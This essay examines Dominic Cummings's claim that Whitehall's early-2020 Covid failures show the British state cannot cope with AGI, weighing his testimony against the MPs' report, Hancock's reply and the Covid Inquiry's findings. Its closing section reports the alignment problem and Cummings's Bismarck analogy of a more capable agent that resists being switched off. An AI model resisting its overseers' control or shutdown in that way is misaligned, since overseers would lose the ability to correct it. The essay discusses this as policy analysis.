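# Dominic Cummings's argument that Whitehall's Covid failures show the state cannot handle AGI

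## What Cummings told Parliament about early 2020

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist who ran Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum, and was Boris Johnson's most senior adviser in Downing Street from July 2019 to November 2020. He argues that the British government failed against Covid-19 because of how the state is built. He also argues that a state that could not cope with a pandemic it had expected for years will not cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. The Covid half of his argument rests largely on evidence he gave to Parliament on 26 May 2021, and the AGI half comes mostly from his Substack newsletter, interviews and talks.

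"Whitehall" means the central government departments and the permanent officials who staff them. A minister answers to Parliament for each department, but an unelected official, the permanent secretary, heads it and controls its staff. No. 10 is the prime minister's office in Downing Street. The adjoining Cabinet Office coordinates the rest of government, and the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior official, works there. Ministers also bring in special advisers, such as Cummings, who are political appointees and leave when the minister leaves. People usually called Cummings chief of staff or chief adviser, but he explained in *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (Cummings, 2023) that he could not hire, fire or formally give an order to any official. His power depended on how far officials thought Johnson listened to him.

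COBR (often written "Cobra") is the government's emergency committee, named after the Cabinet Office briefing rooms where it meets. Helen MacNamara (2023), Deputy Cabinet Secretary during the pandemic, told the Covid Inquiry, Baroness Hallett's statutory public inquiry, that COBR works well for floods and terrorist attacks but badly for a crisis that lasts months. SAGE is the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies. In 2020 its advice reached Johnson mainly through Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer.

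### The plans that everyone believed in

The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2021) is the transcript of more than seven hours of questions to Cummings from the health and science committees. His account starts on 25 January 2020, when he texted Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, to ask how thoroughly Hancock had looked into preparations for something like Ebola or a flu pandemic. Hancock replied that there were "full plans up to and including pandemic levels" and that stress tests were under way.

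Cummings had been running red teams (groups whose job is to find the flaws in a plan) on other parts of government, but he admitted that he never had one examine the pandemic plans. He thought that a single Saturday spent reviewing the documents with outside experts would have shown that the claims of readiness were hollow. No. 10 realised this only towards the end of February. Until then, he said, nobody at the centre of government behaved as if there were an emergency, although the World Health Organization had declared one on 30 January. Johnson went away for a fortnight, other senior people went skiing, and Cummings spent much of early February on a rail project and a ministerial reshuffle. On 3 March the government published its coronavirus action plan. Ben Warner, a physicist whom Cummings had hired to build a data team, leafed through it, called it a press release and asked where the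 actual plan was.

MacNamara's evidence helps to explain why so few people had checked. Pandemic flu had topped the national risk register for so long that she assumed it was the one thing the country was sure to be ready for. An unusually experienced permanent secretary ran the health department, and Hancock repeatedly told the Cabinet that plans existed. In early March she asked to see "the plans" so that she could fit the decision-making structures around them, and eventually learned that nobody had anything she could recognise as a plan.

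### One peak or two

Officials at this stage took it as certain that no vaccine would arrive in 2020. They also believed that the British public would refuse both a lockdown and the kind of testing, tracing and quarantine then in use in Taiwan and South Korea. It followed that most of the population would catch the virus before the country reached herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a virus runs out of new people to infect. The government could influence only the timing.

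Cummings said officials thought suppressing the virus in spring would be a mistake because it would return once restrictions ended, in winter, when the National Health Service (NHS) is under strain every year. They saw a choice between one peak over the summer, with herd immunity by September, and a suppressed first wave followed by a worse one, with herd immunity by January. They chose the summer peak and hoped to flatten it with mild measures. According to the caption of a chart circulated in COBR papers, Chinese-style restrictions might stop a major epidemic, but at the risk of a large one later, and the advice was to avoid that risk.

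The government saw little purpose in mass testing if most people were going to be infected anyway, and on 12 March it stopped testing in the community. Cummings recalled advice that cancelling sports events would hardly slow transmission and might push spectators into pubs. He said nobody in the health department drew the obvious conclusion and proposed shutting the pubs.

Hancock said publicly on 15 March that herd immunity was not part of the plan, and Cummings told the MPs that this was false. Much of their disagreement is over wording. In his later statement, Cummings said that nobody wanted most of the country to catch Covid, but that policymakers assumed until about mid-March that it would. MacNamara also remembered this assumption as the orthodox view, which scientists and senior health officials presented and No. 10 repeated. She said her colleagues treated immunity as permanent,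 and she recalled no discussion of reinfection.

Greg Clark, one of the two committee chairs, calculated during the hearing that if two thirds of 60 million adults were infected and one in a hundred of those died, 400,000 people would die. Cummings agreed that the numbers had been obvious. Officials accepted this toll because they thought a winter peak would kill even more. If Cummings is right, their mistake was to consider too few options. He and his allies came to favour keeping infections below what hospitals could manage while the state built up testing, treatments, vaccines and hospital capacity, but he said that until about 12 March nobody in government thought anything of the sort was possible.

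### From 12 March to the lockdown

Cummings had doubts well before he acted on them. From about 25 February, outsiders were urging him to prepare for a lockdown. On 5 March SAGE recommended only shielding the old and the vulnerable, and he did not tell Johnson that SAGE was wrong. He began to push for faster action on the night of 11 March, in a message to Johnson and Vallance arguing that moving too late was much more dangerous than moving too soon.

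At 7.48 the next morning he texted Johnson that the Cabinet Office had no plans and that the country faced between 100,000 and 500,000 deaths. He expected to spend the day discussing whether to tell households with symptoms to stay at home. Then national security officials arrived with a request from Donald Trump that Britain join a bombing campaign in the Middle East that night, and the parallel meetings on the two subjects disrupted each other. Meanwhile Johnson's girlfriend was demanding that the press office deal with a story in *The Times* about the couple and their dog. The government decided on household quarantine and did not join the bombing.

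Cummings also said that Mark Sedwill, the Cabinet Secretary, had suggested that day that Johnson go on television and compare the policy to old-fashioned chickenpox parties. MacNamara remembered Sedwill saying he expected that some families might hold such parties, but she did not recall him recommending them.

On the evening of Friday 13 March, Cummings, Ben Warner and one of Johnson's private secretaries were in the prime minister's study, sketching a "plan B" on a whiteboard. The government's graphs showed that the official policy would overwhelm the NHS several times over, even in the best case. MacNamara came in after talking to Mark Sweeney, the official coordinating with the health department, who had heard for years that there was a plan for this and had now discovered that there was none. She told the group that the country was heading for disaster and that thousands would die.

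This is the most dramatic scene in the testimony and one of the best supported. MacNamara called Cummings's version "essentially accurate", though by her own account she regularly disagreed with him about how to run the government. She said she had been alarmed because Sweeney's team had found that nobody had settled what household isolation meant in practice, including how many days people would stay in and whether the isolation periods of different household members would overlap.

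On Saturday 14 March Warner took Johnson through the graphs, and the group told him that he would have to lock the country down. They also told him that no lockdown plan existed, because SAGE had not modelled one and the health department had not written one. The government improvised for the next nine days. On 16 March Johnson asked people to keep their distance but left pubs and restaurants open. On the 18th SAGE was still divided over a lockdown. On the 19th Cummings found no working plan, not even a telephone helpline, for the people the government was about to tell to stay at home for their own protection. A small team put a plan together over two nights without sleep. Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March.

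### A late peak and a vague probability

Cummings attributed part of the delay to two fairly technical mistakes. The charts in front of ministers showed the epidemic peaking in June, about twelve weeks away, so people in the early March meetings believed they had weeks to decide. But the virus had spread further and faster in January and February than anyone had realised. With so little testing, the best remaining signal was the number of patients in intensive care, who had caught the virus some time before. On 16 March the data system consisted of the head of the NHS in England reading intensive care figures from scraps of paper while Cummings wrote them on a whiteboard and doubled them on his phone. A week after the lockdown, he said, official graphs still showed the peak in June.

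Cummings agreed with an MP's recollection that the government had thought Britain was four weeks behind Italy and then suddenly decided it was two. If cases doubled every five days, the rate assumed on the whiteboard, a two-week error meant about seven times as many infections as the government had thought.

The other mistake was planners' use of the phrase "reasonable worst-case scenario", which in late February Cummings understood as the worst thing that could happen but was not going to. On about 2 March he heard an official probability for it of 20%. By 13 March scientists were telling No. 10 that it had become the central planning assumption. Cummings cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on the danger of words like "reasonable" and "likely", which people interpret differently. But a number would have helped only if people had acted on it. If the worst case meant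 500,000 deaths, the top of the range he had texted to Johnson, a 20% chance of it meant 100,000 expected deaths, which was surely reason enough to treat the situation as an emergency on 2 March.

### What a delay costs

If infections double every *T* days, waiting *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). A week's delay multiplies infections by about five if they double every three days, and by about 2.2 if they double every six. The only doubling time in the testimony is the five days on the whiteboard, so the table's rows for three and six days are illustrations, not estimates of how fast the virus was spreading. The 16-day column covers the time between 7 March and the actual lockdown, because Cummings told the MPs that Britain should have locked down in the first week of March at the latest.

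| Doubling time | Infections after a week's delay | Infections after 16 days' delay | Extra lockdown for each week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | × 5.0 | × 40 | 33 days |
| 5 days | × 2.6 | × 9 | 20 days |
| 6 days | × 2.2 | × 6 | 16 days |

The last column illustrates his claim that an earlier lockdown is also shorter, which he credited to the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers, among others. Its figures are based on another illustrative assumption, that infections halve every two weeks under lockdown, so each doubling the government allows beforehand takes another two weeks to reverse.

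These calculations probably overstate the effect of waiting, because they leave out everything else that slowed the virus. Cummings later said that frightened people had begun staying at home and keeping their children out of school before the government changed course. Still, because growth is exponential, a modest error in the doubling time can greatly change the estimate. An official who thinks infections double every six days, when they actually double every three, will expect a week's delay to roughly double them, when it will make them about five times as numerous.

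### His diagnosis

Asked why all this had happened, Cummings gave four reasons, scattered over the day, and blamed the "wiring" of the system for them.

Cummings put most emphasis on diffused responsibility. A minister is nominally in charge of a department but cannot dismiss the officials who run it. When something goes wrong, the minister, the permanent secretary and the Cabinet Office can each blame the others with some justification. As an example, he said that on 16 March No. 10 asked what the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit thought of departments' pandemic plans and learned that the unit did not have them. No. 10 had assumed the unit had been scrutinising them for six to eight weeks. MacNamara, speaking from the official side, similarly said the Cabinet Office thought the health department was preparing for the whole of government, while the department was concentrating on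 hospitals.

Cummings also complained that the civil service fills most senior posts from within, "like a caste system", and so shuts out people with the skills a crisis demands. His own examples only partly support this. Several of the people he praised came from outside, but others were serving officials, including the woman who led the team that built the shielding scheme. He also said that the system weeds out brilliant people in the junior and middle ranks before they reach the top, which is a complaint about promotion as much as recruitment.

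He also blamed incentives. Politicians focus on the next day's headlines, he said, and officials do best by avoiding attention and following process, even when doing so is about to kill people. In late March officials reported that the health department had been turning down ventilators because sellers had raised the price. The department was also shipping protective equipment from China by sea because it always had, so the equipment would arrive months after the expected peak in hospitals.

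The last reason was secrecy. SAGE's papers and models were not public, so its members reinforced one another and dismissed critics who had not seen the evidence. Cummings said he gained the confidence to challenge the policy only after showing documents to outsiders: Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal; Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Ben Warner's brother Marc, who ran Faculty, an AI company already working for the NHS. They told him to forget the complicated models and get the government to act as soon as possible. When Hassabis presented his numbers to SAGE on 18 March, some members called them too simple, and Gowers defended them. Cummings argued that the alternative would have surfaced at least six weeks earlier if the process had been open in January.

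Three people who turned out to agree with Cummings are weak evidence that publishing the models would have helped. In his later statement he wrote that public health experts in February and March were overwhelmingly against lockdown. Publishing the models would have brought in many of those experts too, and someone in No. 10 would still have had to choose between them and the mathematicians. MacNamara's account of her confidential briefings for opposition politicians is better evidence for openness, because it shows an outsider spotting a flaw in the advice without any modelling. On 2 March the shadow health secretary was told that football matches were safe because they took place outdoors, and replied that fans also travel on crowded trains and go to the pub.

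The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, accepted much of Cummings's diagnosis. In its response, *The Covid failures according to Dominic Cummings*, Bronwen Maddox agreed that power and accountability are too diffuse and that civil service jobs should be open to outside competition. But she thought Cummings was too sweeping to be fully credible, gave little detail about what the civil service had done wrong, and was better at diagnosis than at remedies. Cummings did acknowledge exceptions to the failures he described, chiefly the Vaccine Taskforce, which was set up outside normal departmental rules to secure vaccines.

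Cummings opened by saying that ministers, officials and advisers like him had fallen "disastrously short" of what the public had a right to expect, and he apologised to the families of those who had died unnecessarily. MPs pressed him on why a well-known critic of groupthink had waited so long to act. He said he had been frightened, because everyone with official standing was telling him that suppression would make the winter far worse. If he persuaded Johnson to adopt it and they were right, he would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. He now thought he should have acted in January, and said that "if I had acted earlier, then lots of people might still be alive."

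AI comes up several times in the seven hours of testimony, but never as a danger. It is mentioned as a long-term project that Faculty had been building for the NHS, in questions about patient data, and as the expertise that made Hassabis worth consulting. When Cummings listed other threats Britain might be badly prepared for, he named solar flares, an anthrax attack and a virus as deadly as Ebola or smallpox. He had already written about AI safety between 2016 and 2019, according to his 2023 statement.

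## Whether the institutions or the people in charge caused the failure

Cummings could be right about nearly everything that happened in early 2020 but wrong about the cause. He says the institutions were badly designed. If they were, the same delays should occur under other leaders, and the units that avoided them should be ones that worked outside the usual rules.

His critics blame the leaders, mainly Johnson, Hancock and Cummings himself. If they are right, the same departments should do noticeably better under more attentive leaders, and bad leaders should keep failing even with good advice. It is also possible that the scientists were wrong and the politicians roughly followed their advice. In that case, governments given the same advice should have made the same mistake at the same time, however they were organised, and stopped once the advice improved.

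These explanations overlap, since a well-designed institution is supposed to catch a careless prime minister's mistakes as well as a scientist's. But the explanations lead to different predictions in a few cases.

### What the MPs put to Cummings

At the May 2021 hearing, Greg Clark pointed out that COBR had met five times before March 2020. According to the House of Commons transcript, Cummings said he did not think he had gone to those meetings and that he had not advised Johnson to go. He had sent Ben Warner and one of Johnson's private secretaries instead, and Vallance and Whitty had briefed him separately. He said that many COBR meetings consisted of people going through PowerPoint slides, and that the meetings leaked, so he held sensitive conversations elsewhere.

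Cummings's reason for keeping Johnson away from COBR was more damaging. Johnson regarded the virus as a scare story, "the new swine flu". Officials in No. 10 feared that if he chaired the committee he would tell everyone not to worry and promise to have Whitty inject him with the virus on live television. If the committee worked better without Johnson, he was a large part of the problem.

Clark asked Cummings why he had not got COBR changed if he thought so little of it. Cummings replied that his authority was extremely limited and that his formal title was only "assistant to the Prime Minister". In January he had tried to reorganise the No. 10 offices and lost the argument.

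Jeremy Hunt, a former Health Secretary who chaired the health committee, focused on the delay between 7 March, when Marc Warner warned Cummings that the official plan "could easily be mad", and the night of 11 March, when Cummings first urged a change of course. At the five-day doubling time on the whiteboard, infections would have nearly doubled in that period. Cummings's defence was that he was afraid of overruling the experts and being wrong. This is believable, but it describes one man's hesitation, and it is hard to see which civil service rule caused it.

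### Hancock's reply and the MPs' verdict

Hancock responded to Cummings's allegations on 10 June 2021, at a hearing also recorded in a House of Commons transcript. Clark began by noting that Cummings had promised supporting documents by 4 June and had sent none, so the committees would count the allegations as unproven. Hancock denied ever telling Johnson anything he knew to be untrue. He said his January text about "full plans" was accurate because Cummings had asked about Ebola or pandemic flu, and the plans were for flu.

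James Phillips, a scientist who joined No. 10 in April 2020, considers this a convenient excuse. In *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, he points out that a flu as lethal as the one in 1918 would have been much worse than Covid. He seems right, since a severe flu would also have required most of what was missing in March, such as usable data and a way to support people shut in at home.

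Hunt asked why nobody had offered ministers the South Korean approach of mass testing and contact tracing. Hancock agreed that, as far as he could remember, nobody had done so before the lockdown. Hunt said SAGE did not model the approach until April or discuss its effects until May. Hancock blamed a lack of capacity, since Britain could carry out only about 2,000 tests a day at the end of February and had no large diagnostics industry. He thought the country had done well where it was already strong, as in science and the NHS, and badly where it had little to build on. If he is right, the quality of the leaders and the design of Whitehall mattered less than what the state could already do.

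Hancock also unintentionally supported Cummings's argument by describing a clear example of diffused responsibility. The budget for protective equipment limited the price the department could pay, and the limit became unworkable when world prices rose sharply. Hancock thought it was a Treasury condition, but was fairly sure the Chancellor had not known of it until Hancock complained. He would say only that it came from "somewhere within the machine".

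Cummings and Hancock were still quarrelling in 2023. When Hancock told the Covid Inquiry that year that on 13 March 2020 he had urged Johnson to lock down, Cummings accused him of "flat out lying", according to HuffPost UK's *Cummings accuses Hancock of flat out lying to the Covid Inquiry*.

In their joint report of 12 October 2021, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, the committees' MPs ranked the early decisions on distancing and lockdown, and the advice behind them, among the most important public health failures in the country's history. They criticised ministers, officials and scientists for sharing a fatalism about the spread of the virus, and thought Britain should have learned more from East Asia. Cummings similarly emphasises groupthink, but the MPs blamed the scientists more than his argument about "wiring" would suggest.

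### What the Covid Inquiry found

Baroness Hallett's first report, Module 1, is the best official support for the institutional explanation. Published in July 2024, it covered preparedness before the pandemic. She found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, with a single strategy dating from 2011 and a complicated system of bodies responsible for emergency planning. She recommended red teams to challenge official plans. Several prime ministers held office between 2011 and the pandemic, and Cummings was in No. 10 for only the last few months of that period, so his and Johnson's conduct can explain little of what she described.

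Module 2, published on 20 November 2025, dealt with the decisions themselves. Hallett concluded that the British, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments had all done "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, misleading assurances from the health department made a slow start worse. Markson (2025) reported in *Covid Inquiry*, an article for *Civil Service World*, that the department's permanent secretary, Chris Wormald, failed to correct the false impression Hancock had given No. 10. Hancock's assurances were a failure of leadership, but Wormald's silence is arguably the kind of institutional failure that Cummings had in mind.

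Hallett was kinder to the scientists than the MPs had been. She judged SAGE's advice to be high quality, and said it was less effective than it could have been partly because the government never clearly stated its objectives. But the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that she also found government scientists had underestimated the speed of the virus. Early on, they had advised holding back restrictions until nearer the peak, to help build up herd immunity. These findings are hard to reconcile. The most charitable reading is that the scientists competently answered the wrong question, because nobody had told them whether the aim was to flatten the epidemic or to stop it.

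The Inquiry praised Cummings's "commendable action" in changing the strategy in March (Markson, 2025). But it also found that he had contributed significantly to a culture of fear and distrust in No. 10, and had used misogynistic language, including in an attack on MacNamara. It found that he had strayed far from the proper role of a special adviser by trying to make decisions that belonged to Johnson, who was content with this. It also concluded that he had probably broken the advisers' code of conduct through his part in Mark Sedwill's departure as Cabinet Secretary and his attempt to move MacNamara to another department.

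This seems at odds with the "extremely limited" authority that Cummings described to the MPs. Both descriptions may be fair, because he had little formal power but could borrow a great deal of Johnson's. Still, the toxic culture is a poor explanation for the first failure, the late lockdown. The most specific incidents, including Sedwill's departure and the pressure on MacNamara, came after it, in the summer of 2020 or later.

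Comparing the four governments also provides a rough test. The Inquiry found no problem of culture or leadership in Wales, and good professional relationships among decision-makers in Scotland, yet that spring both governments acted as late as the one in London. Both relied heavily on the British government and its scientific advice, so their lateness fits a shared mistake about the virus better than bad behaviour in Downing Street.

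The responses of the UK, Welsh and Scottish governments diverged in autumn 2020. The UK government imposed weak measures in England despite warnings, then locked it down on 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed to do more, but waited until 23 October to start a two-week "firebreak". Scotland quickly brought in strict local restrictions. Its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

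Mistaken advice cannot explain England's second failure. Badly built institutions do not explain it very well either, because officials in Edinburgh belong to the same civil service as those in London. Cummings himself says he pressed Johnson to lock down that September and Johnson refused, which puts the blame on a person.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

In the most contested sentence of Module 2, Hallett wrote that locking down on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than Johnson did, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. The figure came from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and from a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues, who fitted a model of transmission to data from the English epidemic, then ran it again with earlier restrictions. In the model, deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600,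 though the lower number had a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if every assumption in the model was right, the earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of 19 February 2026, criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for overstating the certainty of the reduction by saying modelling had "established" it. Ferguson also confirmed, when the regulator asked, that the model had brought forward both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March. The 23,000 figure therefore estimates the effect of introducing all these measures earlier, and cannot show how much of the benefit would have come from the legal order.

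In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word "established" was too definitive. But he stood by the conclusion that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

Other critics think the number is wrong. An article in UnHerd (2025) called it "not credible" that acting one week earlier could have nearly halved the deaths. It cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study that found that excess deaths were no lower in countries that had acted earlier. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

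The estimate is arithmetically plausible. If locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths by 48%, the delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9, which is less than the 2.6 that a five-day doubling time would give. The main uncertainty is how people would have behaved without any instructions. If fear was already keeping people out of pubs, infections would have slowed anyway, and the government's measures deserve less credit. It is hard to resolve this by comparing early and late lockdowns across countries, because governments often locked down in response to epidemics that were already severe.

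The estimate's direction is more reliable than its size. In any case, it measures the harm done by the delay and is not evidence about who or what caused the delay.

### How Cummings and the government responded

Cummings accused the Inquiry of "cover-ups and rewriting history". He had turned down an offer to respond to its findings before publication, calling the process "insider corruption". He said the experts had "advised us to do almost nothing". UnHerd (2025) reported that he told a podcast a month later that the first lockdown was defensible because "there was no system, there was no testing".

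Phillips supports Cummings. He says the Inquiry chose its witnesses by job title and, to his knowledge, asked only one of the scientists working inside No. 10 for a statement. It therefore heard mostly from the people whose systems had failed, and missed the junior officials and outsiders who had repaired them. This is a serious criticism, though Phillips admits to an obvious bias as one of those outsiders. He is less convincing when he argues that the Inquiry's slowness proves the fault is structural, since a legal inquiry with 166 witnesses can be slow for reasons unrelated to a pandemic.

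The UK Government (2026) published its response to Module 2 on 25 March. Jones (2026), the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that the government had updated its crisis manual, the Amber Book, which now sets out principles for running a taskforce in a long emergency. The chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will also be invited to SAGE from the start. By making these changes, the government concedes that structures matter, but Jones announced nothing about who can appoint or dismiss officials, which Cummings sees as the problem.

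### Other countries

Cummings told the MPs that institutions across the Western world had failed to hear the alarm in January. This is true, but it is a problem for his argument. An American president can appoint and dismiss the heads of federal departments, which is roughly the power Cummings complains is missing in Britain. Yet by 25 February his own contacts were telling him that America was "completely screwing this up".

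Some countries with British-style institutions did well. Hunt pointed out to Hancock that Australia and New Zealand, like Taiwan and South Korea, had begun closing their borders by mid-March 2020, and that all four had kept cases below 2% of their populations. Australia and New Zealand inherited the Westminster system, in which ministers answer to parliament and a permanent civil service works under them. They are also remote, which gave them time and made their borders easier to close. In London, Cummings told the Inquiry, many people called the idea of closing the borders racist, and experts advised that it would delay infections by a "relatively trivial amount", according to PoliticsHome (2024).

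Taiwan's advantage seems to have been experience. Cummings said its government raised the alarm around New Year's Eve 2019 and followed a plan made after the scare of earlier outbreaks such as SARS. South Korea had been through MERS, another coronavirus. Both countries have large permanent bureaucracies, which counts against Phillips's argument, which Cummings could also make, that the defect belongs to modern bureaucratic states in general. A diagnosis that broad would also give less support to changes aimed at Whitehall's peculiarities.

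### Furlough and the Vaccine Taskforce

The furlough scheme is evidence that the British state could do some things quickly. It paid 80% of the wages, up to £2,500 a month, of employees whose firms had no work for them. The Chancellor announced it on 20 March 2020, and the tax authority opened it for claims a month later. It eventually supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. Permanent officials built it inside ordinary departments during the weeks when Cummings says the government machine had collapsed. They could do so partly because employers already sent the tax authority their payroll data, which fits Hancock's point about existing strengths.

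The Vaccine Taskforce looks more like evidence for Cummings. Vallance wanted a dedicated team separate from the health department, and the business department set one up in the spring of 2020. Its first officials had little expertise in pharmaceuticals, according to the *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025). Kate Bingham was a venture capitalist who had spent her career building biotech companies. On 5 May, Hancock asked her on Johnson's behalf to take over as chair. Her conditions were a direct line to the prime minister, a base in the business department, fast decisions, a dedicated budget and a term of only six months.

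She explained her reasons in oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). She expected the feuding health and business departments to interfere unless she had Johnson's authority. Without a budget of its own, the Taskforce would have had to take each contract round "endless departments" and then to the Treasury, which would have refused it and sent it round again.

The Vaccine Taskforce followed more of the normal rules than its reputation suggests. Bingham got the job without an open competition, but only after thorough checks for conflicts of interest. Her steering group could recommend contracts but not approve them. A committee of ministers made the large spending decisions, and officials in the business department made the smaller ones. The Business Secretary answered to Parliament for all of it. The most important departure from normal practice was probably that the government was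 willing to pay for several vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study estimating that Covid vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. Those figures cover all the lives saved by the vaccines. Britain would have obtained some vaccines without the Taskforce, so the Taskforce's own contribution was the lives saved by getting them sooner. Bingham said the Taskforce failed to secure antibody treatments for people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine.

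People who blame the institutions say the Taskforce worked because it bypassed them. Phillips lists it, along with rapid testing and wastewater monitoring, as a new system that succeeded while established ones failed. Their opponents reply that the same state created it under the same prime minister. A government scientist had the idea, and civil servants negotiated the contracts. Bingham rejected the suggestion that it succeeded because outsiders ran it, and said the civil servants on her team had been very good at contracting, project management and diplomacy. Hallett's list of reasons for the success begins with decades of global research.

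New bodies run by outsiders could also fail. NHS Test and Trace was set up in 2020 under Dido Harding, another outsider, and the MPs' joint report called its performance slow, uncertain and often chaotic. Bingham also had relevant expertise and a narrow goal, and she could draw on an industry that had begun organising itself to manufacture vaccines in February, before anyone in government asked it to.

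The Taskforce's later history may be the strongest evidence for Cummings. Johnson had also asked it to make Britain more resilient to future pandemics, and Bingham told the Inquiry that it had achieved this only "very modestly", because nobody in government was responsible for carrying out its recommendations. Ministers closed it in 2022 and divided its work between other bodies. In her *Module 4 Report* (2026) on vaccines, published in April, Hallett urged the government not to let the capability of 2020 decline.

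## Why Cummings thinks a state that failed on Covid cannot handle AGI

Cummings was pessimistic about AGI before Covid. He set out most of this view in March 2019, four months before he entered Downing Street, in the blog post *On the referendum #31* (Cummings, 2019).

Much of the post is about military technology and procurement, and in it Cummings argued that poor management usually stops governments from using new technology. Everyone could see by the end of the First World War that tanks were possible, but over the next twenty years British and French officials never worked out how best to use them. His modern example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It began with six people, avoided the usual procurement process and had software in use against ISIS in just over six months. He later praised the Vaccine Taskforce for much the same reasons.

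Cummings was less sure about AGI, and called himself "extremely non-expert but interested". He quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Two physicists Cummings admired thought 50 to 80 years more likely. Cummings said he could not judge between them, and that even brilliant researchers are often bad at foreseeing breakthroughs in their own field. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

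The post also describes a dilemma about secrecy. Cummings thought that secret, centralised projects hide their mistakes and leak anyway. He said that the world had survived its nuclear weapons by luck, and that he would bet China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind. Open projects let outsiders find flaws, but they improve by trial and error, and AGI may not allow any errors because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making sure that a system more intelligent than people wants what people want. Cummings quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who said that anyone building such a system has "to get it right on the first try". He asked, without answering, whether humanity was "snookered".

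He had little hope that politicians would help. He wrote that many of them still did not understand television, though their careers had depended on it for seventy years. Scientists, in his view, wrongly assumed that a group of very clever people with real power must be working on the most dangerous problems. He also reported researchers' fear that politicians and the media would switch suddenly from complacency to panic. He later described a similar switch in Downing Street in the first half of March 2020.

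The resemblance is impressive, but it also means that Cummings found in 2020 what he had expected to find. His record of foresight also calls for caution, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) noted that critics had attacked him for adding a reference to "Sars coronavirus" to another March 2019 post after the pandemic had begun.

### What he said after Covid

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cummings said he had worn an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in No. 10 to make the point that people there should be watching AI, and that colleagues thought this extremely eccentric. He also said British intelligence agencies could find out a great deal about China's AI projects if told to, but that nobody told them to because politicians were not interested and the agencies had become cautious after Iraq.

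He also described a meeting on biosecurity in the summer of 2020, where officials assured him that the threats he asked about were impossible or ten years away. He then asked a young scientist he had brought, apparently James Phillips, who replied that he had done nearly all of it himself in the laboratory in the previous two or three years. If the story is accurate, officials were badly out of date about a dangerous technology several months into a pandemic.

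The closest Cummings came to telling Patel that the state would fail on AGI was to compare the alignment problem to Otto von Bismarck, the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman. Bismarck, he said, was more able than his rivals and treated every attempt to constrain him as an attack. People all over Europe wanted to switch him off but could not, until he was old and the Kaiser dismissed him. The analogy somewhat weakens the complaint about Whitehall, because if less intelligent people cannot reliably control something more intelligent, even a superb civil service might fail.

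Cummings made this claim directly at New College, Oxford, on 19 November 2024, in a conversation that City Journal later published in edited form. The physicist Shivaji Sondhi suggested that Cummings was highly pessimistic about whether existing states could cope with AI, and Cummings agreed. His reason was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it.

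Cummings argued that governments had regulated gain-of-function research disastrously before 2020, and that Covid, whatever its origin, should have changed their attitudes but did not. He accused American health agencies of blocking or undermining proper inspections, and bureaucracies across the West of covering up what they had funded. Yet gain-of-function research, he said, is "almost trivially simple" compared with AI. Experts can weigh its benefits against its risks, decide on rules and enforce them. With AI, nobody can yet sensibly weigh the unknowns, and the people building the systems completely disagree with one another. If political institutions cannot manage the simple problem, or even discuss their own incompetence honestly, he found it "practically impossible to imagine them coping with AI".

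This argument is stronger than the one from Covid alone because it is about regulating a dangerous technology rather than responding to a disease. It also covers the period after Covid, when governments had been given a grave warning and, in Cummings's view, wasted a second chance. However, he makes the research sound easier to regulate than it is. Virologists have argued for years about which experiments count as gain-of-function and whether any of them help to prevent pandemics. His named examples are American, so they are weak evidence about Whitehall. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order pausing federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. The order came late, but the institutions Cummings had written off were able to issue it.

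If the cover-ups Cummings alleges took place, the reason would be that the agencies responsible for oversight had paid for some of the research. Governments did not build the leading AI models, so they have less of their own past to hide, but they may still go easy on companies they hope will bring investment.

In the same conversation, Sondhi asked about Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, and his proposal that America should race ahead of China to superintelligence and then negotiate from strength. Cummings thought the plan was hopeless. He said the America that ran the Manhattan Project and Apollo no longer exists, because the people who could run such projects now build companies like SpaceX. He also said China would take extreme measures rather than let a rival make China's armed forces irrelevant. Governments had misjudged each other in 1914, in 1939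 and over Cuba, he argued, and with AI they might not even know whether a person or a machine was behind the other side's actions.

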